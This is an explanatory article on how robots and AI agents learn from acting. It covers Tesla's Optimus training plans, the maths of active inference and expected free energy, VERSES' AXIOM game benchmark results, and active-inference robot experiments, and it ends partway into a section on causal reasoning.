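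Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors that Tesla still had to solve the Optimus robot's AI, mechanical design and reliability, including making sure that a robot doesn't wear out after a month (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). He expects this to take until around the end of 2027, when Tesla would start delivering robots to other companies. The hand is the hardest part of the hardware. Its fingers have to be soft enough to hold delicate things but tough enough to survive constant use, and they can't heal the way skin does.

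The AI also lacks data. Tesla can train its driving software on millions of journeys recorded by its cars, but there is no such fleet of robots. To fill this gap, the company plans an Optimus Academy, where 10,000 to 20,000 robots would practise a wide range of tasks. Stanciuc (2026), in *Musk says training Tesla's Optimus robots is like raising a toddler*, reports that the robots would begin by watching people. They would then improve through what Tesla calls self-play, partly in simulation and partly in the real world.

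If 10,000 robots practised for ten hours a day, they would produce 100,000 hours of experience daily, about twice what people were uploading to Figure's Index in September. Their logs would also record each motor command and what happened after it, whereas a video of a person folding a towel contains no motor commands.

"Self-play" usually means that a program learns a game such as chess by playing against copies of itself. This works well partly because the rules determine who won, and because starting a new game takes almost no time or effort. Housework and factory work are harder to practise this way. A person or another model has to judge whether the robot folded a shirt properly, and then someone has to crumple it again for the next attempt. Simulation makes both steps easy, but simulated cloth doesn't behave exactly like real cloth. Tesla hasn't published results that show how well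 its robots handle these problems.

Musk compares the robots to small children, who start out wobbly and learn by playing. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software team, also says people learn to navigate the world this way. The comparison is partly right, because a practising robot would learn from the results of its own movements, like the kittens that walked. This would answer one of the main objections to training on recordings.

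But toddlers mostly choose for themselves what to play with, and they need far less practice. A five-year-old has been awake for roughly 20,000 hours, and on the assumption above the Academy's robots would together accumulate five times that in a day. The robots would also pool their experience, which children can do only by imitating and talking to each other. So the Academy might produce a very capable robot, but the process would resemble childhood mainly in that the robots learn by acting.

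### The promised demonstrations

In October Musk promised that within a month or two Tesla would release a video of Optimus doing tasks nobody had programmed in advance. 科创板日报's *特斯拉人形机器人或迎新进展！马斯克：两个月内放出交互视频* (2026) shows that the video had still not appeared by 19 November, when Musk again promised it within two months. He said it would be authentic, with no hidden operator. Tesla has reason to stress this because people helped control Optimus remotely in some earlier demonstrations, including a video of it folding clothes and a 2024 event where it mingled with guests.

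Tesla also planned to show the latest Optimus live at a robotics summit in California on 1 and 2 December, but it is unclear whether the robot appeared or what it did there. Groktimus, a program that Tesla developed with SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI company xAI, did appear at that time. *머스크, 게임하는 AI '그록티머스' 라이브 공개…테슬라·스페이스X AI 통합 가속* (함, 2026) describes the program playing the video game *Diablo IV* from the on-screen image, without any robot hardware.

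*刚刚，马斯克AI拿"FSD"直播打《暗黑4》，自动驾驶变自动代打！* (henry, 2026) quotes Elluswamy as saying that Groktimus uses the same technology as Tesla's self-driving software and Optimus. A fast network turns the last five seconds of video into mouse movements and key presses, while a larger Grok model handles strategy, a division similar to that in Figure's Helix. Some viewers suspected that a person had briefly taken over. Others pointed out that the on-screen display of key presses did not prove that the AI was sending them.

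If the stream was genuine, it is decent evidence that Tesla's method can react to fast-changing images in real time, which NEO's January controller couldn't do. It is much weaker evidence that the method can handle household or factory work. A mouse click works the same way whatever the object on the screen is supposed to weigh, so the game didn't test the robot's hands or its ability to judge force.

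## What is active inference, and how does it differ from how foundation models are trained?

Active inference is a theory of the brain that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others have developed over about twenty years, and some engineers want to build AI on it. A foundation model learns mostly from data that people chose, while an active inference agent chooses its actions partly to learn from the results. De Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, thinks a team of toddlers would probably beat the current humanoid robot football champions. He doubts that further work on today's control and learning algorithms is the best way to close that gap.

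### Surprise and free energy

Suppose a cup is behind one of two doors, and an agent thinks each is equally likely. The cup's position is a hidden state, *x*. The agent can glance at a cue, *o*, which points to the correct door 90% of the time. Its generative model gives a probability to every combination of hidden state and observation:

*p*(*o*, *x*) = *p*(*x*) × *p*(*o* | *x*)

Here *p*(*x*) is what the agent believed before looking, and *p*(*o* | *x*) is how likely each cue is if the cup is in a given place.

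The cue points left. In the agent's model, the probability that the cup is on the left and the cue points left was 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The probability that the cup is on the right and the cue points left was 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Using Bayes' rule, the agent divides each probability by their total, 0.5, so its belief that the cup is on the left rises from 50% to 90%.

The surprise of an observation is −log *p*(*o*), which here is −log 0.5, or 0.69 nats, the same as for a fair coin toss. (A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms.) Surprise only measures how improbable the observation was under the model. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* that the agent needn't feel surprised.

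With two doors, the total is easy to compute. But de Vries gives the example of a model with 80 unknown quantities that can each take ten values. Bayes' rule would then require adding up 10⁸⁰ terms, about as many as there are electrons in the universe. The agent can avoid this by starting with a guess, *q*(*x*), and adjusting it to reduce the free energy:

*F* = Σ *q*(*x*) × log [ *q*(*x*) ÷ *p*(*o*, *x*) ]

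Free energy (*F*) equals the surprise plus the divergence between the agent's guess and the exact Bayesian answer. Divergence measures how different two sets of probabilities are and is never negative, so free energy can't be lower than surprise. Changing the guess doesn't change the surprise, so when the agent changes its guess to reduce *F*, the guess gets closer to the exact answer without the agent having to know what that answer is.

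Free energy also equals complexity minus accuracy. Complexity is how far the guess has moved from the earlier belief, and accuracy is how well the guess accounts for the observation. For the cue that points left:

| Belief that the cup is on the left | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −1.20 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 0.37 | −0.33 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.80 |

The figures are rounded. Free energy is lowest at 90%, where it equals the surprise. It is higher if the agent ignores the evidence and stays at 50%, or overreacts to it and jumps to 100%.

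According to the theory, perception reduces free energy by adjusting beliefs. Learning reduces it more slowly by changing the model itself, for instance when a cue turns out to be right only 70% of the time. An agent can also reduce free energy by acting, since its actions change what it senses.

The usual argument is that minimizing surprise would not keep an animal in a dark, silent room where nothing happens, because the animal's model includes the expectation that it will eat and stay warm. Without food or warmth, the room would soon become very surprising.

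### Deciding where to look

When the agent plans, it doesn't yet have the observations, so it has to score each plan by what it expects to observe. This score is the expected free energy. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, write it in a form equivalent to

*G* = −E[ log *C*(*o*) ] − E[ information gain ]

where E means an average over the outcomes the agent predicts, and *C*(*o*) is the probability that its preferences give to an outcome. Strange as it sounds, the theory encodes wanting something as expecting it. Information gain is the divergence between the agent's beliefs after and before an observation. The agent chooses the plan with the lowest *G*, so it favours plans that should bring preferred outcomes and plans that should teach it something. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* (2026) uses the common names for these two benefits,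 pragmatic value and epistemic value.

The glance reduces the agent's uncertainty from 0.69 nats to 0.33, an information gain of about 0.37 nats.

Now suppose the agent has two moves and can open only one door. Finding the cup has a preference score of 3, and everything else scores 0. These scores are logarithms, so under *C* finding the cup is about 20 times as probable as any other outcome. The agent can also use a move to look under a card and see whether a coin there shows heads or tails, but the coin has nothing to do with the cup.

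| Plan | Chance of finding the cup | Expected preference score | Information | *G* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a door, then wait | 50% | 1.5 | 0.69 | −2.19 |
| Glance at the cue, then open the door it indicates | 90% | 2.7 | 0.69 | −3.39 |
| Look at the coin, then open a door | 50% | 1.5 | 1.39 | −2.89 |

The agent glances at the cue. This is better than opening a door at once because it provides some information about where the cup is while the agent can still use it. The information term doesn't account for the advantage, since opening a door also reveals where the cup is, and the agent ends up gaining the full 0.69 nats under either plan.

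A planner that only maximises reward would therefore also glance first if it planned two moves ahead, because glancing raises its chance of getting the cup from 50% to 90%. If it planned only one move ahead, it would open a door at once, since the glance itself earns no reward. So gathering useful information before acting is no evidence that an agent values information for its own sake.

The active inference agent prefers looking at the coin to waiting and would accept a small penalty for looking, whereas the reward maximiser values looking no more than waiting and would refuse to look if there were any penalty.

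The agent can even give up reward for information. If finding the cup scores only 1, *G* is −1.59 for the cue plan and −1.89 for the coin plan, so the agent looks at the coin and has only a 50% chance of finding the cup. This happens whenever the cup's score is below about 1.7.

De Vries argues that the curiosity in active inference is shaped by the agent's goals, and so favours useful learning. This is true in the sense that strong preferences outweigh idle curiosity, but the formula adds the two terms whether or not the information will help. A designer could leave the coin out of the agent's model, but then the designer would be deciding what is relevant. *What active inference still can't do* (2025) argues that neither active inference nor any other framework in cognitive science has explained how minds work out what is relevant.

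### Predictive coding and next-token prediction

A brain could reduce prediction errors through predictive coding. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (Rao, Sathish and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which higher areas of the cortex send predictions to lower ones, and the lower areas send back the part of the signal that the prediction missed. The brain uses this error to quickly correct its estimate of what is there, and to slowly change the strength of its connections so that it predicts better in future. It also gives more weight to errors from reliable signals. For example, someone walking in thick fog should rely less on their eyes and more on their memory of the path.

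Some evidence supports this. Researchers have found neurons in the visual and auditory cortex that seem to signal predictions or errors. In monkeys, when an image produced a large early response in higher face-selective areas, lower areas were later less active, as expected if predictions from the higher areas cancel the signal in the lower ones.

Like active inference, next-token prediction favours models that assign high probability to their data, because the pretraining penalty, −log *p*, is the surprise of the next token under the model. But a language model keeps a long stretch of earlier tokens available, while predictive coding carries the past forward in a running estimate. Predictive coding also learns from errors available locally at each level, whereas standard training sends an error signal back through the whole network. This difference in learning method may not matter much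 for what the system learns, because the two methods give the same result under certain conditions.

The larger difference is where the data come from. Suppose a language model trains on stories about our cup. If the stories never mention the cue, the model can't do better than 50:50 on the word "left" or "right", and its average penalty stays at 0.69. If they mention the cue, the model can learn to use it, and the penalty falls to 0.33, a drop equal to the 0.37 nats that the glance provided. But during pretraining the model can't get the cue when a story leaves it out, or open a door to check its guess.

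*Generating meaning* (Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, including Friston, 2024) argues that this difference is essential. It acknowledges intriguing similarities between brains and generative AI, but says that an animal's model has to capture and control what the animal will sense as a result of its actions. Animals can therefore intervene in the world and keep testing their best models, which the paper argues is necessary for genuine understanding.

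Pretraining data include the results of many tests, because people write down what happened when they tried things. A model can learn from these results, but it can't choose a test that would resolve its own uncertainty. That should matter most for questions nobody has written about, such as which drawer sticks in a particular kitchen. It is harder to judge whether passive learning also prevents "genuine understanding", because *Generating meaning* doesn't include an experiment comparing two learners that differ only in whether they can act.

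### How far do AI agents narrow the gap?

Many foundation models now learn from their own actions after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model might try to fix a program, run the tests, read the error message and try again, so what it reads depends on what it did. Running a test to find out which of two functions contains the bug is much like glancing at the cue.

Rao and colleagues think language-model agents have only "pseudo-actions", because developers either add special tokens for using tools or treat every token the model writes as an action. They raise the familiar objection that language models lack grounding, since a model can write "This avocado is soft" without ever having pressed one. They also object to using the same network to predict the world and choose actions. They would add a separate network for choosing actions, which would send a copy of each command to the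 predictive network, as the brain does when it moves a muscle. Separating the two makes it easier to reuse knowledge, so an agent that knows the kitchen shouldn't have to relearn it when the task changes from finding a cup to finding a kettle.

"Pseudo" is a fair label for a word in a chain of reasoning, but less fair for a command that deletes a file. The missing copy may not be a serious problem either, because an agent's commands stay in its context window, where the network can use them to predict what comes next. Rao and colleagues also cite weak results on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2, but GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the benchmark's successor under one set-up makes that evidence much less persuasive.

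Their point about mixing goals with predictions is stronger. Pretraining teaches a model what text is likely, and reinforcement learning then changes the same parameters to make rewarded text more likely, so the model's outputs no longer reflect only what it has learned about its data. Active inference has a similar problem because it represents goals as expectations. An agent that expects to find the cup because it wants the cup could easily misjudge where the cup is. Millidge and colleagues suggest keeping two models, an unbiased one of what will probably happen and a biased one of what the agent wants to happen.

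Some differences remain. Reinforcement learning usually rewards success at a task, so an agent learns to gather information when this helps it succeed. Developers can add a bonus for exploring, but in active inference the value of information is part of the basic score. De Vries also argues that an agent with only a general signal of novelty or uncertainty can't identify what it is uncertain about. To decide whether to look behind the door or under the card, it needs separate beliefs about the cup and the coin. A language model may represent such beliefs somewhere in its internal states, but its training doesn't require it to calculate how much it would learn from each possible action.

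Active inference also describes agents that keep learning for as long as they act, whereas a foundation model's interactive training normally ends before people start using it. That training is usually brief, as Pezzulo and colleagues noted in their comparison of brains and robots. Reinforcement learning gives a model much of the ability to test its guesses, but the model still acquires most of its knowledge from data it didn't choose.

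### Can the free energy principle be wrong?

Active inference is often said to follow from the free energy principle, which concerns anything that keeps its structure over time, from a cell to a football team. Critics object that no observation could refute it, since it can explain an animal's exploring as reducing uncertainty and its staying at home as avoiding surprise.

De Vries's account of the principle partly supports them. The principle assumes that a system changes under random disturbances, keeps returning to a limited range of states, and has internal states that affect the outside world only through its senses and actions. Given these assumptions, one can describe the system as if it were minimising free energy. But de Vries says the equations don't require us to interpret its internal states as beliefs. On this account the principle is like a theorem, so an experiment could show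 that it doesn't apply to some system, but not that it is false.

The mathematics of the free energy principle can be criticized like any other. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) replied to a technical critique of how the principle works in simple linear systems. They accepted the critique's results but disputed part of its interpretation and said that it didn't undermine the principle.

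Defenders of the free energy principle usually reply that scientists should test specific models built on it. Failing to find error signals in the cortex would count against predictive coding, for example, although finding them wouldn't favour the free energy principle over other theories in which brains predict. Some models are still hard to test. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* describes a theory on which what people consciously see can't change without active inference. A clear counterexample would challenge the theory, but the paper defines active inference so broadly that stopping all of it might make the person unconscious. It is more practical to test the prediction that reducing active inference should slow or prevent such changes.

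The objection matters less for AI, because engineers can test the machines they build with a design principle even if the principle itself can't be falsified. But the principle's generality isn't evidence that those machines will work. De Vries accepts that the engineering case is still largely unvalidated.

### Where does the curiosity come from?

Millidge and colleagues averaged the ordinary formula for free energy over future observations and found that the result has no drive to explore, although supporters often say that curiosity follows naturally from minimising free energy. In the first table above, moving from 50% to 90% belief added 0.37 to complexity, which counts against the agent in the ordinary formula but in its favour in expected free energy. Millidge and colleagues show that subtracting the expected information gain from their averaged formula gives expected free energy,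 so the curiosity is built into the definition.

They say that their version actively discourages exploration. But information also improves the accuracy term, which counters this effect. If the agent's beliefs are exact, the two effects cancel and only the preference term is left. An agent using that version would look at the cue to get the cup but ignore the coin.

Millidge and colleagues propose starting instead from the divergence between the future an agent predicts and the one it wants, which produces the same information term. Millidge's later *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) generalises the point: agents seek information when they try to match a whole distribution of outcomes, but not when they only try to maximise the probability of the outcomes they want.

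There are two main replies. De Vries derives expected free energy from ordinary free energy, but has to add "epistemic priors", which make the agent expect to choose plans that keep its options open and lead to informative observations, so the designer is again putting the curiosity in. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) starts from physics instead, and finds that the most probable paths of certain systems look as if they maximise information gain while minimising cost. The argument by Millidge and colleagues does not rule out such a derivation, because it covers only models in which time moves in steps.

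Researchers also write expected free energy in several ways, and the choice can affect behaviour. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) examines four formulations and tries to unify them. De Vries uses the sum of risk (how far the predicted states are from the preferred ones) and ambiguity (how poorly the observations would reveal the state). On that version, looking at the coin scores no better than looking at a blank wall, because neither view is ambiguous. Engineers can still use whichever formula works best, but these differences weaken the claim that anything that survives must be curious in this particular way.

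### Is it reward maximisation under another name?

Da Costa and colleagues, who include Friston, show that one can read the logarithm of a preference as a reward, and vice versa. As the preferences grow stronger, the information term matters less. In the limit, the plan with the lowest expected free energy is also one that maximises expected reward, and the information term only breaks ties. In the cup example, raising the score from 1 to 3 was enough to make the agent ignore the coin.

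The standard implementation of active inference still falls short of the best possible reward when it plans more than one step ahead. It scores fixed lists of actions, such as "glance, then open the left door". That list finds the cup only half the time, because it opens the left door whatever the cue shows. The planner therefore gives the glance no credit for helping to find the cup, and would rate the coin above the cue however much the cup was worth. A newer method, sophisticated inference, works backwards from the last move and lets each action depend on what the agent will have seen by then, as the plans in the table do. Da Costa and colleagues prove that it can maximise reward over any finite number of steps. The proof assumes that the agent knows how the world works and makes exact inferences, which real agents can't do.

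This makes it harder to present active inference as a completely different kind of intelligence. De Vries sees an advantage in not having to design a separate reward, but someone who wants a cleaning robot still has to specify what a clean room is. Active inference adds a particular way of valuing information and requires the agent to have an explicit model of its world. Some reinforcement learning systems also have such a model, and others receive a bonus for seeking information.

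Da Costa and colleagues suggest comparing the theories with human behaviour. As well as choosing what has brought the most reward so far, people try things at random, deliberately choose options they know little about, and like to keep their options open. But a good reward maximiser would do much of this too, because exploring often brings more reward in the long run. Experiments like the coin one would be more decisive, because they offer people information that can't help them get anything else they want.

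## Have active inference systems learned more like people?

The best evidence comes from simple arcade games, where a program based on active inference learned faster than some strong deep learning systems. Assumptions built in by its designers helped it a lot, and its search for new information contributed little.

### The claim

On 19 December 2023, the company VERSES published an open letter to OpenAI's board as a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times*. It asked OpenAI to act on its charter's promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. In an undated follow-up, *The Science and Standards Behind the Breakthrough*, VERSES called active inference "the needed breakthrough" that large language models lacked.

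VERSES objected that developers freeze language models after training, and that the models need vastly more words than infants do to learn a language. It thought the second objection would rule them out as models of human intelligence even if they performed as well as people. That objection is about how the models learn, so the mathematical proofs of 2026 don't refute it. VERSES also said its own methods would match or beat deep learning, particularly at learning from little data, and promised results over the following year.

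VERSES doesn't think a single, centralised AGI is the right goal, and would prefer a network of cooperating agents. Its *Research Roadmap* nevertheless identifies one stage as corresponding to AGI. At that stage, an agent plans by predicting what it would believe after taking a given action. AXIOM, which VERSES researchers published in May 2025, fits the stage below that, basic active inference.

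### How AXIOM learns a game

Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues (2025), in *AXIOM*, describe a program that learns to play games from the pixels on the screen. It contains no neural network. Suppose it is playing a version of *Breakout*, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. Its model has four parts:

1. Objects. AXIOM sorts the pixels by colour and position into at most 32 groups, or slots. It treats each group as one object, with a position, speed, size and colour.
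2. Types. It classes objects of similar colour and shape together, so what it learns about one brick applies to the others.
3. Motion. It builds up a library of rules such as "ball in free flight" or "paddle moving left", which all the objects share.
4. Interactions. It records the circumstances in which each rule applied, including where the object was, what was nearest to it, what the player did and whether the score changed.

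Each motion rule has the form

*x*(next) = *D* × *x*(now) + *b*

where *x* lists an object's properties, and *D* and *b* are fixed numbers for that rule. One such rule can describe a ball moving in a straight line but not a bounce. AXIOM handles the bounce by switching rules when the ball gets close to the paddle.

AXIOM learns from each frame as it arrives and doesn't store old frames to train on again. If nothing in the model explains a new observation well enough, the program adds a component. Every 500 frames it also tries merging similar interaction records, and keeps a merger if the simpler model predicts at least as well. For example, AXIOM might lose a point at each of three places where the ball gets past the paddle. Merging the three records lets it predict a lost point at places in between, where it has never missed the ball.

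Before each move, AXIOM generates 512 sequences of 32 actions and runs each one through its model three times. It scores each sequence by adding the predicted reward to one tenth of the predicted information gain, then performs the first action of the best sequence and plans again. The score is a form of expected free energy, but the designers chose the weight of one tenth. In practice, the information gain term is therefore quite similar to the exploration bonus that some developers add to reinforcement learning.

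### Ten games and ten thousand steps

The VERSES team also designed the ten games in the test. The games use single-coloured shapes and have two to five possible actions for the player. Each program had 10,000 steps to learn a game, or about five and a half minutes at 30 steps a second.

Heins and colleagues compared AXIOM with two deep reinforcement learning programs known for learning from relatively little data. BBF learns which actions lead to rewards without building a model of the game, while DreamerV3 learns a world model with neural networks. The table gives each program's average total score over ten runs, with a separate entry for AXIOM with its information term switched off.

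| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate (fly between pipes) | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
| Bounce (*Pong*) | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross (cross a busy road) | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive (dodge other cars) | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Explode (catch bombs) | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits (catch fruit, avoid rocks) | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold (collect coins, avoid dogs) | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
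| Hunt (collect items, avoid obstacles) | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact (*Breakout*) | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump (jump over obstacles) | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |

The standard version of AXIOM beat both rivals in six games, tied with the better one in two, and came last in Cross and Drive. Heins and colleagues write that it did at least as well as the others in every game, but their own figures for Cross and Drive contradict this.

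AXIOM's lead in Gold and Hunt was very large. Over 100,000 steps, BBF eventually reached about the same score in Hunt that AXIOM had reached in 10,000, but DreamerV3 still made no measurable progress in that game. Neither caught up with AXIOM in Gold.

AXIOM's model is also small. It ends up with 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters, compared with about 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. Updating the model takes 18 milliseconds a step, compared with 135 for BBF and 221 for DreamerV3, but planning with 512 sequences takes AXIOM about 534 milliseconds a step. The team says that AXIOM and BBF each need about 30 minutes per game on one high-end graphics processor, and that DreamerV3 needs two and a half hours. But AXIOM's step times imply about 90 minutes per game when planning with 512 sequences, so it is probably faster than DreamerV3 but slower than BBF.

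### Where the efficiency came from

Heins and colleagues also tested AXIOM with parts removed. Without merging, its score fell from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt, so generalising from single events was very important in games where the player moves freely around the screen.

Removing curiosity, however, raised the average score in eight of the ten games. Many of these differences were small compared with the variation between runs, and curiosity seemed to help in Bounce. The team's explanation for the higher scores is that collisions are informative at first, so a curious agent keeps colliding and losing points.

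In Cross, a player who never leaves the bottom of the screen should score about zero, which is better than any program managed. The version without curiosity hit a few cars, stopped trying to cross, and got the best score in the table. So a low score in Cross doesn't mean that curiosity is useless. It might help in a longer game or one where rewards are harder to find, but it wasn't the reason AXIOM learned quickly in these games.

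The built-in assumptions are a more likely reason. The designers built AXIOM to model the world as distinct objects that mostly move in simple ways and affect each other when they are close. The program uses only the nearest object to predict an interaction. In one variant, the team set the distance at which objects interact by hand instead of letting AXIOM learn it, and the average score rose in nine of the ten games. This illustrates Chollet's point that developers can increase a system's skill by building in knowledge.

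The games also suit these assumptions. VERSES says it replaced the accidental quirks of Atari games with "designed regularities" that mirror physical intuitions, to test whether such assumptions lead to "human-like sample efficiency", meaning that a program learns about as much from the same amount of experience as a person would. The results are good evidence that the right assumptions help a lot. They are weaker evidence about general intelligence, because nobody has written down equally good assumptions for working in a kitchen or holding a conversation. Heins and colleagues acknowledge that they engineered the assumptions, and hope that future systems will infer them from data.

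BBF and DreamerV3 had no built-in representation of objects, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of representing objects from the benefit of active inference. *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* introduces OC-STORM, which would be a better comparison because it adds objects to a learned world model but keeps deep reinforcement learning. If OC-STORM learned these games as quickly as the active inference system, active inference itself would explain little of that system's advantage.

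Like AXIOM, infants seem to start with some built-in assumptions, but people's assumptions work in far messier surroundings. When Heins and colleagues changed all the colours halfway through, AXIOM often classed familiar objects as new ones and had to relearn how they behaved. A person would probably realise quickly that a blue bomb falls like a red one.

The team could reduce the problem by telling AXIOM to ignore colour, which is easy because its variables have readable meanings. That didn't help in games where good and bad items had the same shape. The colour change had no visible effect on BBF, perhaps because BBF hadn't learned much by then.

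The results also include no human scores, although the designers intended people to be able to learn the games within minutes, so "human-like" efficiency hasn't been shown. An outside firm, Soothsayer Analytics (2025), has assessed AXIOM's theory and performance and compared it with DreamerV3, in a report that VERSES hosts on its site. The code is public, so other researchers could also run AXIOM on games that VERSES didn't design.

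### Active inference in robots

In July 2025, Corrado Pezzato and colleagues applied active inference to household tasks in which a simulated mobile robot moves objects. One model chose among skills such as grasping, while another controlled the robot's whole body. They reported that, without any prior training, the system outperformed earlier controllers and could recover from failed steps.

However, *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* (Da Costa, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) lists Pezzato's work among studies in which people had hard-coded the structure of the model. The robot needed less training partly because its designers had already built in which things to keep track of and how they were related. This is useful engineering, but children don't learn to tidy a room this way.

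In a 2025 *Science Robotics* paper, Jun Tani's group tried an approach closer to child development. Their network, based on the free energy principle, learned short instructions together with the robot-arm movements they described. This addresses Pezzulo and colleagues' complaint that engineers usually teach a system language first and action later. When the group trained the network on a wider range of verb and noun combinations, it got better at carrying out new ones. But its vocabulary was very small, so it is hard to tell whether the method would work for ordinary speech.

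A more recent approach is to let a neural network learn the model. Li, Jafari and Matta (2026), in *Benchmarking Generative Trajectory Models for Active-Inference Control*, start from the three jobs such a network would have to do: propose useful actions, predict what will happen if the robot takes some other action, and judge how strongly each observation supports different beliefs about the world.

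Their simulated task was to push a ball uphill, around an obstacle and into a goal on a board that could tilt left, right or not at all. The training data came from 216 successful demonstrations and about 65,000 short experiments, in which the researchers restored a recorded moment and sometimes tried a different action. They then compared four kinds of network:

| Network | Successful attempts | Error in ball position after six steps | Correct guesses of the tilt | Time per action |
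|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 81 of 90 | 7.1 mm | 99% | 57 ms |
| Conditional variational autoencoder | 49 of 90 | 8.7 mm | 99% | 6 ms |
| Flow matching | 43 of 90 | 14.4 mm | 99% | 200 ms |
| Autoregressive Transformer | 2 of 90 | 44.9 mm | 79% | 49 ms |

Diffusion, like flow matching, starts from random numbers. The autoencoder generates a plan from a compressed code, and the Transformer builds one piece by piece, much as a language model writes text. (The Transformer's failure says little about large language models, because it was a small network trained only on this task.)

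The autoencoder predicted the ball almost as well as the diffusion model, but it succeeded much less often. So a good world model isn't enough if the system can't also generate good actions. The system also needs correct beliefs. During the attempts in the table, the researchers gave each network the true tilt. When they gave the diffusion model the wrong tilt, its success rate fell by 80 percentage points.

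In a second experiment, the tilt changed without warning after ten actions. The diffusion model typically needed three observations to become 90% confident of the new tilt, but twenty actions after the change it favoured the correct tilt in only five of 12 trials. The ball had slipped away from the pusher, and the training data had no examples of what happens next. After further training on demonstrations of recovery, the model typically needed one observation to reach 90% confidence and favoured the correct tilt at the end of all 12 trials.

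These experiments test parts of an active inference agent, which Li and colleagues haven't yet combined. In the first experiment, the networks didn't use expected free energy to choose actions. In the second, the networks watched recordings, so they couldn't nudge the ball to find out how the board was tilted. They only had to choose between three tilts the researchers had specified, and their parameters stayed fixed. A person who lost control of the ball could learn from the mistake, whereas the diffusion model needed its developers to collect new demonstrations.

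### Why it is hard to scale

Planning is one obstacle. Three possible actions over 32 steps give almost two quadrillion sequences (3³²), and AXIOM samples only 512 of them. A humanoid has far more choices, because it has many joints and each can move by any amount. It also has to act faster. Figure's Helix uses 200 commands a second, and at that rate 32 steps would cover only 0.16 seconds. A robot that plans a whole chore would have to plan in larger steps, such as "open the drawer", and a person or a program has to work out those steps.

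Learning the model's structure is probably harder. To learn about a kitchen from scratch, an agent would have to discover which hidden quantities matter and which influence which. Da Costa, Ansari and colleagues point out that just ten variables allow over a trillion possible networks of influence. They propose fixing most of the design in advance and searching over only four settings, such as the number of levels of abstraction. Even so, they say that learning structure and parameters together on a large scale is the main unsolved challenge.

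De Vries gives the example of deciding whether a model of a ball in flight should include the wind. Ideally, an agent would notice that it doesn't know and collect the observations it needs to decide. He says it is still an open question how to build this ability into the kind of system he recommends.

In that system, the model is a network of small calculations, and each one runs again only when its inputs change, so a new sensor reading doesn't force the robot to recompute everything. The robot can also stop calculating at any moment and act on its current beliefs, which is useful when a footballer has a few hundred milliseconds to decide whether to pass. De Vries thinks the same kind of calculation could work for every part of a robot, and that chip designers could build hardware from many copies of one simple unit.

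Most AI hardware and software has developed around neural networks, so active inference starts at a disadvantage. The most mature open-source toolkit for de Vries's approach, RxInfer, isn't yet as robust or well documented as engineers expect. Few engineers know both the mathematics and the electronics.

### Combining active inference with foundation models

A learned model can greatly reduce the computation needed for planning by suggesting which actions to consider. Li and colleagues tested this separately, using a perfect simulator to score the suggestions. With about 50 milliseconds of planning time per decision, a standard search method failed in all 18 attempts at the ball task. A planner that started from a neural network's suggestions succeeded in 16 of 18, and in all 18 when the start and goal positions were new. The standard method did much better when it had more time, so the network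 mainly saved computation.

A foundation model could plausibly play the same role on a larger scale. For example, a VLA could suggest several ways to pick up a glass, and an active inference system could choose between them while tracking its uncertainty about the glass. If it couldn't tell whether the glass was full, it might look from another angle first. This would give the foundation model a way to seek information for a purpose, and designers wouldn't have to write a model of every household object.

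Foundation models could help with perception too. AXIOM finds objects by grouping pixels of similar colour, which would work badly on a patterned shirt. OC-STORM already relies on a pretrained vision model to pick out objects. But such a hybrid would undermine part of VERSES's original argument, because its fast learning would depend on a network already trained on a huge number of images.

AXIOM still operates at a far smaller scale than foundation models. Its largest model has 1.6 million parameters, while the slow network in the first Helix has 7 billion. AXIOM learned ten games of coloured shapes, one at a time. VERSES's *Mastering Gameworld 10k in Minutes with the AXIOM ‘Digital Brain’* promises a path from arcade games to "Real World Domains" in its subtitle, but the AXIOM study tested the system only on the games. Foundation models have proved famous theorems and controlled robots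 in unfamiliar homes.

Foundation models can also learn small games. GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score, under one set-up, on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. Neither GPT-6 Astra nor AXIOM learned from experience of the game alone, because GPT-6 Astra had vast pretraining and AXIOM had its designers' assumptions. If AXIOM could learn the ARC games about as quickly as people do, without new assumptions for each one, that would support VERSES's claim much more strongly than AXIOM's results so far.

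## Do foundation models learn causes or only correlations?

An agent that acts can find out what its actions cause. A foundation model gets most of its knowledge from records of what people saw and did, so critics argue that it learns which things occur together but not what would happen if somebody changed one of them. Recent models can discover the causes in small systems they have never seen, sometimes more reliably than human adults, but they do much worse in larger systems where they have to decide what is worth testing.

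### Observing, intervening and imagining otherwise

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question. Suppose a café manager wants to know whether trays prevent broken glasses. Half the staff are careful and half are careless. Of the careful ones, 90% use a tray, compared with 10% of the careless ones. Careful people break a glass on 2% of trips and careless people on 20%, whether or not they use a tray.

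The first level is observing. Nine in ten tray users are careful, so the breakage rate with a tray is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%

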